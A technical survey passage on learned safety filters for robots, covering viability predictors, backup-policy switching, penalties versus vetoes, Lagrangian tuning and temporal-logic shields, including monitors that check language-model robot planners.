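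A classifier that accepts too many doomed states slows the search towards its unfiltered speed, but the planner can still find a solution. Refusing viable states is more dangerous here. It usually speeds up the search by making the tree smaller, but it can stop the planner from finding any solution if the refused states lie in a narrow passage that every solution must use. In the rooms, the car's planner solved 37 of 40 runs within the time limit with the filter, and all ten runs without it. Ten unfiltered runs are too few to attribute the failures to the filter, because a planner that fails 3 times in 40 would still solve all ten almost half the time.

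A planner that prunes every state labelled nonviable can't correct its classifier for wrongly rejecting some kind of viable state, because it never explores from such states and so never records that the machine could have survived there. Kalisiak and van de Panne suggest applying the filter to a random share of the search steps at first, and raising that share as the classifier improves.

### Ranking complete plans

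A diffusion model is a network trained to turn random noise, in small steps, into something that resembles its training examples. Different noise gives a different result, so the model can generate many plans for the same situation. Ioannidis and colleagues used one to plan the footsteps of a simulated humanoid. Each plan is the next four footsteps, and a separate walking controller, trained beforehand, moves the joints to reach them.

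The training data came from having the controller attempt random sequences of footsteps. Of the 500,000 recorded plans, 350,000 succeeded. The diffusion model learned only from those, while the viability filter learned from the failures too.

The program then repeats the following procedure at every footstep:

1. The diffusion model generates a batch of plans from the state of the body, the height of the nearby ground and the position of the next waypoint.
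2. The viability filter estimates the discounted "alive" score of each plan.
3. The robot takes the first footstep of the plan with the highest score.

The 95% threshold described earlier is a simpler alternative, but Ioannidis and colleagues did not use it in their experiments. With ranking, only the order of the scores matters, so the robot still picks the same plan if the network overrates every plan by the same amount. The same error would let more bad plans past a threshold.

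The order can also be wrong, because the discounted score can rank a plan that is certain to fail later above one with a small immediate risk. The robot may be able to correct such a choice when it replans, if it has not yet reached a state where failure is unavoidable.

Ranking plans by survival alone would normally favour standing still. This robot avoids that because its diffusion model proposes only plans that take real steps towards the waypoint, and the filter picks the one with the best predicted chance of survival.

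In the hurdle test, the filter had information about the hurdles but the diffusion model didn't, so the filter had to pick out the plans that happened to step over them cleanly. Ioannidis and colleagues compared a filter trained offline, on recordings of the random footsteps, with one trained online, while the diffusion model was proposing plans. The table shows how often the robot got over a hurdle, with a hundred runs for each figure.

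| Hurdle height | No filter | Offline-trained filter | Online-trained filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 cm | 52% | 93% | 100% |
| 30 cm | 26% | 85% | 96% |
| 35 cm | 13% | 70% | 83% |

Ioannidis and colleagues give two reasons for the advantage of online training. First, the online filter was trained on the diffusion model's own plans, which are the ones it later has to score. Second, its training target allows for replanning by using the best score among a fresh batch of plans at the next state. An offline label records what happened when the robot followed a fixed sequence to the end, but a plan whose fourth footstep would catch the hurdle can still be a good start if the robot replaces that footstep before reaching it.

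The hurdle figures without a filter show only how hard the task is for a planner with no hurdle information, because Ioannidis and colleagues did not test a diffusion model trained on hurdles. In another task, the robot had to climb onto platforms and down again, and the diffusion model did receive the platforms' heights. The filter helped less here. On 10 cm platforms, the robot succeeded in 97% of runs with or without the online filter, and on 50 cm platforms the online filter raised success from 81% to 97%. The filter made a large difference only at 65 cm, 5 cm higher than anything the walking controller had trained on. At that height, success rose from 21% to 39% with offline training and to 68% with online training.

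A common way to make a diffusion model avoid obstacles is guidance, which alters a plan while the model is generating it. At each step of the generation, guidance shifts the footsteps in the direction that improves some score, here their distance from the obstacle. Ioannidis and colleagues compared this with their online filter in a task where the robot had to walk around cylindrical obstacles:

| Obstacle radius | Diffusion model alone | With guidance | With viability filter |
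|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 19% | 67% | 99% |
| 1.0 m | 11% | 64% | 99% |
| 1.5 m | 0% | 63% | 99% |

Ioannidis and colleagues explain that their filter also checks whether the walking controller can carry out the footsteps. A formula based on distance doesn't account for balance, so it may move a footstep clear of the obstacle but out of the robot's reach. However, the filter was trained on this task for 100,000 episodes, while guidance used a hand-written formula that is difficult to tune. The comparison therefore reflects the benefit of training on the task as much as the difference between ranking and guidance.

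Ranking unguided plans was also faster than generating a guided one. Generating and scoring 100 unguided plans took 0.105 seconds, while generating one guided plan took 0.387 seconds. With 400 unguided plans, the time rose only to 0.123 seconds, because the networks can process a whole batch at once.

In all three tasks, success improved as the number of plans rose to about 50, then levelled off. With only a few plans to choose from, the robot did little better than without a filter. If one plan in ten is good, five samples include at least one good plan 41% of the time. Fifty samples do so 99.5% of the time, so taking more can't help much.

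The robot almost always got past the 1.5 m obstacles with the filter and never did without it. Because the filter only selects among plans the diffusion model generates, the model must have been generating some good ones. But picking plans at random rarely gave the robot enough good footsteps in a row. Ioannidis and colleagues acknowledge that their method explores only plans that the diffusion model is already likely to propose.

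Several filters can also judge the same plan. For a course with platforms, hurdles and obstacles, Ioannidis and colleagues multiplied the scores of three separately trained filters:

combined score = platform score × hurdle score × obstacle score.

Multiplying the filters' scores penalises a single bad score more heavily than averaging them does. Suppose three filters each score plans from 0 to 1. Plan A scores 0.8 on all three, and plan B scores 1, 1 and 0.5. Plan B has the higher average, 0.83 against 0.80, but plan A has the higher product, 0.512 against 0.5.

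The product of the scores would be the probability of surviving all three dangers if the scores were survival probabilities and the dangers were independent. Neither condition holds exactly, because the scores are discounted sums and a clumsy footstep can make the robot fall near any of the three. The product may therefore count the risk of a clumsy footstep more than once. The evidence for combining filters is a video of the robot on the mixed course, without success rates.

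### Switching to a backup policy

When the planner proposes a single action a in state s, the usual rule is:

- if Q(s, a) > τ, execute a;
- otherwise, execute the action of the backup policy.

Here Q(s, a) is the predicted safety of the action and τ is the threshold. Other filters adjust the action smoothly instead of switching.

This rule keeps a recoverable system recoverable if the prediction is correct and the backup is sound, by the induction argument given earlier. The backup can still avoid failure after any action the filter accepts, and it takes over to do so when the filter refuses one.

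The predictor should rate a state as viable only if the available backup controller can keep the machine safe from there. Suppose a car is too close to a wall to stop but could swerve into an empty lane. If the predictor's scores allow for swerving but the only backup is braking, the filter will treat the state as viable and the car will crash. A score learned for the safest possible control therefore supports the safety argument only if the backup can control the machine that well.

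Ju and colleagues extend the rule to two backups in VAPS ("Viability-Aware Policy Selection"). They built it for humanoid robots doing flips, where a bad landing can destroy the robot's delicate hands or the cameras in its head. One backup is the abort policy described earlier, which is meant to land the robot on both feet. The other, the protective fall, lets the robot fall but is meant to keep its head and hands from hitting the ground hard.

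Fifty times a second, the predictors for the flip and abort policies estimate the robot's chance of getting through the next second without a fall. The rule is then:

- continue the flip if its predicted viability is above 0.2;
- otherwise abort, if the abort policy's predicted viability is above 0.87;
- otherwise fall protectively.

The robot can move down this list during a flip but not back up. If an abort starts to go wrong, it can still switch to a protective fall.

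Ju and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.2 so that the filter would interrupt at most 1% of flips that were going well. With this threshold, the robot carries on even when it has only a one-in-four chance of staying up. A higher threshold would give the abort policy more time to recover, but would also interrupt more good flips.

Both predictors learned from simulated falls. Each predictor's training runs started in the states where its policy would take over on a working robot. Ju and colleagues report that this choice of starting states affected the switching decisions more than network type, sensor history length and choice of sensors combined.

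The flip predictor detected 92% of falls and gave an average warning of 0.42 seconds. Versions of SafeFall, an earlier method that predicts whether a run will end in a fall, detected between 79% and 86% and gave 0.21 to 0.32 seconds of warning. Since a flip lasts only one or two seconds, an extra tenth of a second can be enough to get the feet under the body.

They then tested the whole system on a simulated Unitree G1 doing front flips under random disturbances. Of the three simpler rules in the table below, the first never stops the flip, and the other two use the same predictor to decide when to stop it.

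| What happens after an alarm | Flip completed | Robot falls | Head hits the ground | Average peak head force in a fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, flip continues | 62.1% | 37.9% | 27.7% | 955 N |
| Always abort | 59.6% | 7.4% | 5.0% | 1,076 N |
| Always fall protectively | 59.6% | 40.4% | 2.0% | 22 N |
| Full VAPS rule | 59.6% | 26.1% | 1.6% | 29 N |

VAPS reduced head impacts from 27.7% to 1.6% and lowered the flip completion rate by only 2.5 percentage points. But the robot also fell three and a half times as often as under the rule that always aborts, probably in part because the threshold for aborting is strict. In roughly 19 of every 100 flips, it fell under VAPS but would have stayed on its feet if it had aborted. Compared with always aborting, VAPS prevented about three head impacts per hundred flips, and the impacts that remained were much weaker. Whether this tradeoff is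 worthwhile depends on how harmful a controlled fall is compared with a broken head.

Ju and colleagues also tried to replace the separate parts with a single network. Training one policy with damage penalties in its reward lowered head impacts only to 24%. They also trained networks to imitate an idealised version of VAPS that always picked a successful policy. The one with the fewest head impacts still hit the head in 10% of flips, and it completed fewer flips than VAPS. These networks had partly learned how to fall but had not learned when to abandon the flip.

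Replacing the flip policy requires replacing only its own predictor, because the two backups and the abort predictor do not depend on how the flip policy works. Ju and colleagues tested this in simulation on 16 partly trained versions of the flip policy. They report that VAPS protected the head throughout without reducing the number of completed flips.

Ju and colleagues raised the first threshold to 0.3 on a real LimX Oli humanoid doing side flips, so that the robot would switch more often. In 15 of 18 trials, the policy in control at the end achieved its aim. Some of these successes are falls, because the aim of the protective fall is to keep the head and hands safe. The robot completed the flip in two trials and landed on its feet after an abort in nine. There were no matching trials without the filter, so the real-robot results show that the switching works, but not how much damage it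 prevents.

### When every option looks fatal

A tree planner can abandon a bad branch and search elsewhere because the robot hasn't acted yet. Ranking plans by score always produces a choice, even when every plan is bad. But many filters look for the safe action closest to the planner's proposal, and there may be no safe action to find. A hard shove can put a robot in such a state even if the filter has made no mistake.

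FAITH, the method by Zhang and colleagues, then searches for the least harmful action. It measures harm as the negative of the margin, so positive values mean failure and larger values mean worse failure. Its critic, Q(s, a), is likewise the negative of the action's safety value, so a high score predicts serious harm.

One version of FAITH's rule keeps the planner's action if its predicted harm is low enough. If not, it samples 1,025 other actions and picks the passing action closest to the planner's. If none passes, it picks the one with the lowest predicted harm.

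The main version trains a network to give the answer directly. For a proposed action a, the network learns to output the action a′ that minimises

‖a′ − a‖² + λ · max{0, Q(s, a′) + δ},

where ‖a′ − a‖ is the distance between the two actions, δ is a small safety allowance and λ is a large weight. If some actions pass the check, the second term is zero for them, and the best choice is close to the nearest one. If no action passes, the second term is positive everywhere. The network then has to trade distance against harm, and with a large λ the harm dominates.

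How close this comes to the least harmful action follows from a short calculation. Let a* be the action with the lowest predicted harm, and let D be the largest distance between any two available actions. Since a′ minimises the formula, its total can't be higher than that of a*:

‖a′ − a‖² + λQ(s, a′) ≤ ‖a* − a‖² + λQ(s, a*).

The first term on the left is at least zero and the first term on the right is at most D², so

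Q(s, a′) − Q(s, a*) ≤ D²/λ.

Doubling λ therefore halves the largest possible excess in predicted harm. The bound assumes the network finds the exact minimum, and it applies to the critic's predictions, which may be wrong.

Zhang and colleagues first tested FAITH on a point that moves along a line with limited acceleration. The point must stay within one unit of the centre, but it is rewarded for moving towards targets two units away. In 350 of 4,096 random starts, it was already moving outwards too fast to stop in time. From these starts, FAITH braked immediately and overshot the limit by 0.15 units on average, the same as the mathematically best controller. When Zhang and colleagues cut λ to a quarter, the average overshoot rose to 0.33 units, and the point also left the permitted zone from nearly every start where it could have stayed inside.

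Other experiments tested FAITH on a simulated humanoid standing or walking near a zone that represents a person. Entering the zone counts as failure, but falling over does not, which reverses the priority in VAPS. In one task, the robot is pushed at the start of each run. Without a filter, it stayed out of the zone in 22% of runs. With FAITH, it did so in 85%, often by letting itself fall away from the person. The best hand-written filter in the comparison also reached 85%, to the nearest percent, and kept more of the task reward.

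In the runs where every method failed, FAITH reduced the robot's deepest intrusion into the zone by 40% on average compared with no filter, and the best hand-written filter reduced it by 35%. The difference between the two filters is small compared with the variation between runs, so this test gives only weak evidence that FAITH limits unavoidable harm better than a good hand-written filter.

"Least harm" here also means only the smallest depth of intrusion, so a slow touch and a violent blow count the same if the robot's body goes equally far into the zone. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how severe impacts or injuries were, and that their trials on a real humanoid were demonstrations without statistics.

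In the smaller tests, the sampling version was 18 times slower than the network. It matched the network on the moving point, but on a simulated car it was safe in 97% of runs, compared with 100% for the network.

Zhang and colleagues also train the task policy with the filter on, so that it learns which proposals the filter will change. When they trained the car's policy without the filter and added the filter afterwards, the average reward fell from 19.2 to 9.0. A fixed planner can't adapt like this, and it may stall if it keeps proposing an action that the filter refuses.

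### What a check of the first action leaves out

A score of the form Q(s, a) evaluates one action followed by the safest possible behaviour, so it does not depend on the later actions in the planner's plan. Two plans that begin with the same action therefore get the same score, even if one of them ends in a crash.

Suppose the car is 20 metres from the wall and its planner proposes to hold 12 m/s for two seconds. The car would cover 24 metres and hit the wall. It needs 12 metres to stop from that speed. A filter that checks the plan only one 0.2-second step at a time accepts the first step, which leaves the car 17.6 metres from the wall, and the next two, which bring it to 12.8 metres. The fourth step would leave only 10.4 metres, so the filter rejects it and the car brakes as hard as it can, stopping 80 centimetres from the wall.

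The car stays safe, but only by making an emergency stop. A filter that checked the whole plan would have rejected it at 20 metres, where the car could have stopped by braking at 3.6 m/s² instead of the full 6 m/s². Kalisiak, who also used viability models to correct human drivers' steering in simulation, notes that a longer look-ahead allows milder corrections.

Judging a whole plan can make a filter too strict, because the machine may never carry out the later actions. The offline filter of Ioannidis and colleagues, for example, was too strict about footsteps that the robot was going to replace anyway. A predictor that scores whole plans also has more to learn. Each plan for their humanoid contains twelve numbers, three for each of four footsteps, and a longer plan would contain more.

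Checking only the first action is much riskier when the machine carries out several actions before the next check. If the car runs its plan in one-second blocks, the filter still accepts the first 0.2 seconds when the car is 20 metres from the wall. By the next check, the car is 8 metres away, too close to brake in time. Either the filter has to check the whole block, or the machine has to wait for a new check before each action.

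## What changes if low survival odds are penalised instead of vetoed?

A veto at 95% treats a plan with a 96% chance of survival exactly like one with a 99.9% chance. A planner can instead weigh risk against reward by subtracting a penalty that grows with the predicted probability of failure:

score = reward − λ × predicted probability of failure.

The number λ is an exchange rate between the two. With λ = 100, each percentage point of risk costs one unit of reward.

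### Three plans under three rules

Suppose a planner has to choose between these plans:

| Plan | Reward | Survival odds | Score at λ = 10 | Score at λ = 100 | Score at λ = 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.90 | 9.0 | 0.0 | −20.0 |
| B | 8 | 0.97 | 7.7 | 5.0 | −1.0 |
| C | 3 | 0.995 | 2.95 | 2.5 | 1.5 |

A veto at 0.95 removes A, and the planner then takes B because it has the higher reward of the remaining two. Ranking by survival selects C, which has five units less reward but a survival probability 2.5 percentage points higher.

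With a penalty, the planner's choice depends on λ. A and B tie when 10 − 0.10λ = 8 − 0.03λ, which gives λ ≈ 29. B and C tie at λ = 200. The planner picks A when λ is below 29, B when it is between 29 and 200, and C when it is above 200.

Under this rule, a large enough reward can outweigh any risk. A plan with a reward of 100 and a 20% chance of survival scores 20 at λ = 100, so it beats all three plans in the table. A veto would reject it regardless of reward. But like ranking, a penalty still lets the planner choose a plan when every plan falls below the veto's threshold.

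### When a penalty works like a veto

Suppose every plan is certain either to survive or to fail, and the predictor is always right. A fatal plan then loses the full λ and a safe plan loses nothing. If λ is larger than the gap between the highest and lowest possible rewards, the penalty, like the veto, never selects a fatal plan over a safe one. For rewards between 0 and 10, a λ just above 10 is enough.

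Many engineers, however, have no predictor and train a policy with a penalty for crashing. A machine that can no longer avoid a crash can then keep collecting rewards until it happens, and discounting shrinks a penalty that arrives late. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proves that a finite penalty can still be enough if every such machine fails within some fixed number of steps, T.

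The penalty p then lowers the value of every doomed state by at least pγᵀ, where γ is the discount factor. If p is large enough, every doomed state is worth less than every viable one, and the best policy never leaves the viability kernel. That policy never incurs the penalty, so raising p further doesn't change it. It is the best safe policy, and it would also be the best policy under an exact veto.

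The required penalty depends heavily on how the task is rewarded. Massiani and colleagues simulated a satellite that fails if it crashes or drifts out of radio range, with γ = 0.6:

- With a reward of 1 only for resting at the target position, any penalty above zero was enough.
- With a reward of 1 for being near the target at any speed, the penalty had to be 111, because the satellite could earn rewards while hurtling past, too fast to save itself.
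- With a charge for high speed and for using the thruster, the penalty had to be 136. Surviving could now cost something, which made an early crash more attractive.

Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, derive a simple formula for a sufficient penalty. Rewards lie between r_min and r_max at each step, and after a failure the machine receives −C at every step forever. A fatal action leads to failure at most H steps later. The most the machine can collect after such an action is r_max for H steps and −C from then on:

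(r_max(1 − γᴴ) − Cγᴴ) / (1 − γ).

After a safe action the machine can stay safe forever, so that action is worth at least r_min/(1 − γ). The safe action is certain to score higher if the first quantity is below the second. Multiplying both by 1 − γ and rearranging gives

C > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max.

For rewards between 0 and 1, C must exceed these values:

| Discount | Failure within 10 steps | Failure within 50 steps |
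|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.9 | 1.9 | 193 |
| γ = 0.99 | 0.11 | 0.65 |

A penalty applied only once, at the moment of failure, must be 1/(1 − γ) times as large. For γ = 0.9, that means penalties of about 19 and 1,930.

The published proof contains a small error. Thomas and colleagues assume that failure follows within H steps of the doomed state, but in the proof they count the steps from the action that leads into it, one step earlier. Under their assumption, the exponent should be H + 1, which raises the values for γ = 0.9 to 2.2 and 215.

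A viability predictor can also reduce the C that the formula requires. If the predictor recognises a doomed state as soon as the machine enters it, the penalty can start there instead of at the crash. H then falls to 1, and with γ = 0.9 a C just above 0.11 is enough, even if the crash is 50 steps away. Massiani and colleagues likewise advise penalising the earliest doomed state in a chain.

Thomas and colleagues built this penalty into a program that learns a model of the world and trains its policy partly on ten-step runs that the model predicts. It calculates C from the rewards seen so far. On four simulated robots, it earned about as much reward as several model-free safety methods, or more, with a fraction of the violations. Their safety proof for imperfect models assumes that the program plans for the worst of several predicted next states. The program they tested used the average prediction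 instead, because planning for the worst was too cautious and hampered exploration, so the proof doesn't cover it.

### Penalties and tolerated risk

These results concern a veto that tolerates no risk at all. A penalty can't always reproduce a veto that tolerates some.

Suppose the planner can also choose a plan D, with a reward of 5 and a survival chance of 0.98. A veto at 0.975 removes A and B, so the planner picks D. With a penalty instead, no value of λ makes it pick D, because D scores lower than B whenever λ is below 300 and lower than C whenever λ is above 133.

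Massiani and colleagues give an example in which the policy is random. A machine can stay where it is and earn nothing, or take a reward of 1 and then fail. Its risk limit allows it to take the reward one time in ten. With their discount, it does best to take the reward every time if the penalty is below 10 and never if it is above 10. At exactly 10, every frequency of taking the reward scores the same, so training could produce a policy that always fails.

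Thomas and colleagues sketch an extension to random outcomes that has a related problem. They want a penalty that separates actions with a failure probability below p from those with a probability of at least p. Their formula divides by qγᴴ − p, where q is the least probability that a risky action causes failure within H steps. Since q can't exceed p, this number is negative, and dividing by it reverses the inequality. With rewards between 0 and 1, no positive penalty satisfies the condition they started from. An action with a failure probability just below p can still fail, so raising the penalty lowers its guaranteed value too.

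### What very large penalties do to learning

In theory, an engineer who doesn't know the required penalty can choose an enormous one. Massiani and colleagues warn that this may cause poor exploration and numerical problems when a program has to learn the values. They recommend the smallest sufficient penalty. They leave open whether their theorem applies to neural networks.

The one-off penalty of 1,930 illustrates the numerical problem. At γ = 0.9, a machine that earns the maximum reward of 1 at every step collects a discounted total of 10. If a network misjudges the value of an immediate failure by 1%, the error is about 19, nearly twice the value of a perfect run. If such errors spread to neighbouring states, the network can easily misrank the safe actions.

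In experiments by Thomas and colleagues, a larger C led to substantially fewer violations, but the robot's rewards rose more slowly. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) describes how a large λ can also destabilise training by forcing overly large updates. It divides the whole objective by 1 + λ, which keeps the values in a manageable range without changing the order of the plans.

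Common training methods reward a policy for acting somewhat randomly, so it gives every action some probability, including the fatal ones. Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025) prove in *Viability of Future Actions* that no finite penalty makes such a policy perfectly safe, although a larger penalty can make fatal actions as rare as desired. If the penalty exceeds a finite threshold, the policy's most likely action is always safe, so an engineer can train with randomness and switch it off afterwards.

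The more randomness the training rewards, the larger the penalty has to be. But randomness can also help by drawing the policy towards states where many actions are safe. In one test, a simulated pendulum received more reward for leaning close to 40°, an angle from which it could not recover. With a penalty of 90 for tipping past 90°, it leaned towards the target but stopped where it could still recover. Policies trained with more randomness stayed closer to upright and withstood stronger disturbances. On a hopping robot, training with more randomness sometimes produced a policy that just stood still.

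### Letting the program tune the penalty

Instead of choosing λ, an engineer can choose a limit d on the average safety cost and let the program find a λ that meets it. This λ is called a Lagrange multiplier. *SGPC* (2026) gives the standard form:

minimise over λ ≥ 0, and maximise over policies: E[reward] − λ(E[cost] − d).

Training alternates between improving the policy and adjusting λ. λ rises in proportion to the excess when the cost is above d and falls when the cost is below d. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls λ a learned price of violating the limit and notes that the process can oscillate.

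The three plans show why. Suppose the limit is a 5% chance of failure and λ starts at zero. The planner picks A, whose 10% risk is 5 points above the limit, so λ rises. Once λ passes 29, the planner switches to B, whose 3% risk is 2 points below the limit, so λ falls until the planner switches back to A. In the long run, it picks A in two of every seven runs and B in the other five. The average risk is exactly 5%, but a veto requiring 95% survival would reject A every time.

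*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) reduces such swings by also responding to the current size of the violation and to how fast the cost is changing. This method, PID Lagrangian, improved on earlier results in a standard set of simulated tasks. The gain was smaller in *Saute RL* (2022), which introduces a competing method. On a simulated car task, the average safety cost during training was 19.9 without any safety method, 16.7 with an ordinary multiplier and 13.7 with PID Lagrangian. The worst 1% of results with PID Lagrangian had costs of 83 or more. The competing method, which aims to keep almost every run within the limit instead of only the average, had an average cost of 0.2 and a similar task score.

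A λ that suits one task can also be far too large for another. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested fixed values between 0.3 and 1,000 on five simulated tasks to find the largest that kept the average return above 75% of its unpenalised level. That value was 1 for a small navigation task, 10 for a car and a running robot, and 30 for the other two tasks. Using a λ of 30 on the navigation task would cut the average return by at least a quarter.

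Most programs also use one λ everywhere, although some states are more dangerous than others. *EigenSafe* (2025) notes that λ should, in theory, depend on the state and action. The paper still used a single value, and found that it grew large enough during training to enforce the safety constraint.

### When the predictor is slightly wrong

The three rules respond differently to the same prediction error. This table shows which of the original plans each rule picks:

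| Prediction error | Veto at 0.95 | Ranking by survival | Penalty, λ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | B | C | B |
| Every survival chance 3 points too low | C | C | B |
| Every failure risk reported at a third of its true size | A | C | B |
| Only B's survival chance 3 points too low | C | C | C |
| Only A's survival chance 6 points too high | A | C | A |

As with ranking, an error that is the same for every plan leaves the penalised choice unchanged. If every predicted risk is a third of the true risk, the effect is the same as cutting λ to a third. The planner would still choose A with a λ of 100, because 33 is above the value at which A overtakes B, but not with a λ of 50, which would fall to about 17.

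An error that affects only one plan can lead to the wrong choice under either a veto or a penalty. An error of size ε changes a penalised score by λε, so a large λ makes the planner more sensitive to small errors. Suppose λ is 1,000 and plan E has a reward of 8 and a survival chance of 99.4%. E scores 2 and C scores −2, so the planner should pick E. If the predictor underrates E's survival chance by half a percentage point, E's score drops to −3 and the planner picks C. It gives up five units of reward for a plan that is only a tenth of a percentage point safer. A veto at 0.95 would accept E with or without the error.

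Tuning λ automatically adds another source of error, because the program adjusts λ using the same noisy estimates. *Posterior Inference in Latent Space for Scalable Constrained Black-box Optimization* (2025) compared a fixed λ with one that rose when few proposed solutions were feasible and fell otherwise. The fixed λ did about as well on a 200-variable mathematical test problem and notably better on planning a rover's path. The proposed explanation is that early feasibility estimates were too noisy to adjust λ well. The comparison used only four random seeds and concerned optimisation without a trained policy.

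A filter can also combine the two approaches by making its constraint soft. Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, train several networks to predict whether a four-legged robot will stay up for the next H steps. If a proposed action u⁰ falls short of the required safety level by an amount g, the filter changes it to

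u = u⁰ + g·a / (‖a‖² + σ²/λ).

Here a is the direction in which predicted safety rises fastest, σ measures how much the networks' predictions differ, and λ sets the penalty for leaving part of the shortfall uncorrected. If the predictions are identical, σ is 0 and the correction removes the whole predicted shortfall, as a hard constraint would. With ‖a‖² = λ = 1, a σ of 1 halves the correction and a σ of 3 cuts it to a tenth.

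The filter therefore intervenes more weakly when its predictions are uncertain, whereas Dyna-SAuR treats uncertainty as failure. Ju, Peters and Arenz partly offset this by basing the safety estimate on the most pessimistic networks, so the filter also intervenes sooner when the networks disagree.

In simulations with noisy actions, pushes and uneven ground, the robot succeeded more often with this filter than with no filter or with a learned filter that looks only one step ahead. Looking ahead 25 steps, or half a second, worked better overall than looking ahead 50, because the longer prediction was harder to learn and made the filter too cautious on unfamiliar ground. The main comparisons did not include a filter that used the same predictor to veto actions, so they don't show how much penalising instead of vetoing helped.

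## How does a learned filter differ from hand-written safety constraints?

A safety filter's monitor can check a hand-written rule, such as "stay at least 5 metres from the wall", instead of using a learned predictor. Engineers also write more complex rules about the order of events, and programs can work out which actions a rule permits.

### Rules that look ahead

A rule that keeps a car at least 5 metres from a wall allows it to be 10 metres away and driving towards the wall at 12 m/s, when it can no longer stop in time. A rule that requires a distance of at least v²/12 metres, where v is the speed in m/s, rejects this state. A person can write either rule, but the second requires knowing how hard the car can brake. The 5-metre rule is also too strict for slow cars, since it rejects a car 3 metres from the wall moving at 1 m/s, which could easily stop in time. The two rules require the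 same distance only at about 7.7 m/s.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes a program that produces a "shield" from a written rule and a simplified model of the environment. The shield allows an action only if the machine can still obey the rule afterwards, whatever the environment does.

Their example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. While the inlet valve is open, between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second, and up to 1 litre flows out. The valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds to limit wear, and the tank must never overflow or run dry. Most of this fits in one formula:

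G(level > 0) ∧ G(level < 100) ∧ G((open ∧ X close) → XX close ∧ XXX close).

The formula uses linear temporal logic, which adds statements about time to ordinary logic. G means "at every step" and X means "at the next step". Each step lasts one second. Under the last part of the formula, a valve that has just closed must stay closed for two more steps. A matching part sets the same minimum time for staying open.

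The shield stops the controller from opening the valve above 93 litres, a limit that does not appear in the formula. Once open, the valve could let in 6 litres over three seconds while nothing flows out. Starting from 93 litres, the tank would reach 99 at most, but from 94 it could reach 100 and break the rule.

To find such limits, the program treats the problem as a game in which the controller sets the valve and the environment chooses the flows. The program discards any of the tank game's 602 states from which the environment can force a violation. The remaining states are a viability kernel for the worst possible environment, and the shield permits every action that is certain to lead to one of them. A learned predictor estimates from experience what this method computes from a model, so learning is most useful where nobody has an adequate model.

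### Checking a rule about the order of events

Yang, Raman and colleagues (2023), in *Plug in the Safety Chip*, put temporal-logic rules on robots whose planner is a large language model. One rule is "you have to turn on coffee machine before picking up the book". In logic, it becomes

¬is_grabbed(book) W is_switchedon(coffee_machine).

The symbol ¬ means "not", and W means "weak until". The robot must not hold the book until the machine has been on, and if the machine never comes on, the robot must never hold the book.

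A program turns the formula into an automaton, a small diagram of states that keeps track of what has happened so far. For this rule, three states are enough:

| State of the automaton | If the coffee machine comes on | If the robot grabs the book first |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting | Move to "satisfied" | Move to "violated" |
| Satisfied | Stay | Stay |
| Violated | Stay | Stay |

In one trial, the robot had to deliver a book to a bookshelf. The language model proposed "grab book" while the machine was still off. That action would have moved the automaton from "waiting" to "violated", so the monitor rejected it. After receiving an explanation, the language model proposed walking to the machine, touching it and coming back for the book. The monitor then accepted "grab book" because the automaton had reached "satisfied".

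Whether the monitor accepts this action therefore depends on what happened earlier. If someone had switched the machine on and off again, the robot could take the book, even though the room would look the same. A learned predictor that receives only the current camera image could not represent this rule. It would also need some record of earlier events.

The automaton checks whether a rule can still be satisfied logically, not whether the robot can physically satisfy it. For example, another rule requires the robot to put the mail on the office table at some point after it shelves the book. The monitor allows the robot to shelve the book as long as some later sequence of events would satisfy the rule. If the mail is in a locked room, no such sequence is physically possible, but the formula contains no information about locks, so the monitor still allows the robot to shelve the book. Yang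 and colleagues acknowledge that detecting every violation in advance requires a perfect model of what each action does.

### Failures without a formula

A written rule also needs conditions that software can measure. Software can easily check whether a robot is holding a book, but spilled sweets are hard to define with a formula based on positions and speeds. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) study a robot arm that picks up an open bag of sweets. If the arm yanks the bottom of the bag up too quickly, the sweets are bound to fall out, even if it then slows down or turns the bag. To write a rule that detects when a spill becomes unavoidable, an engineer would have to describe how loose sweets slide inside a soft bag.

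Nakamura and colleagues instead train a classifier to recognise spills from examples labelled safe or unsafe, and a world model to predict the results of the arm's movements. The filter then uses the safety value to identify situations that make a spill unavoidable.

### Proof and test results

A proof about a shield covers every case its model allows, including cases nobody has tested. A learned filter usually has only test results, which cannot rule out failures. If a filter completes 1,000 independent test runs without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3% at the 95% confidence level, and this bound assumes that the tests resemble later use. Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026), in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, describe proof-based methods as a compromise between an accurate model, manageable computation and a strong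 guarantee.

A proof also covers only what the rule states. Yang and colleagues measured how often a simulated household robot obeyed between one and five rules:

| Planner | Safe runs, moving between rooms | Safe runs, handling objects |
|---|---|---|
| Language model without the rules | 38% | 30% |
| Language model with the rules in its instructions | 56% | 56% |
| Safety chip, unchecked formulas | 84% | 94% |
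| Safety chip, formulas checked by experts | 100% | 100% |

The perfect scores were nearly guaranteed, because a run counted as safe if it never entered a state that the automaton forbids, and the safety chip blocks exactly those states. The result for unchecked formulas is more informative. A language model translated the rules from English into logic, and its mistakes made the safety chip enforce the wrong rules and reduced task completion in the room test from 98% to 76%.

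*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes RoboGuard, a system in which an engineer supplies general rules, such as not harming anyone, and a language model turns them into specific ones. This model is separate from the one that plans, and it never receives the user's instructions. It reads a map of the scene and writes the specific rules in temporal logic. A program then uses an automaton to check the planner's proposal against these rules and replaces the proposal if it breaks one.

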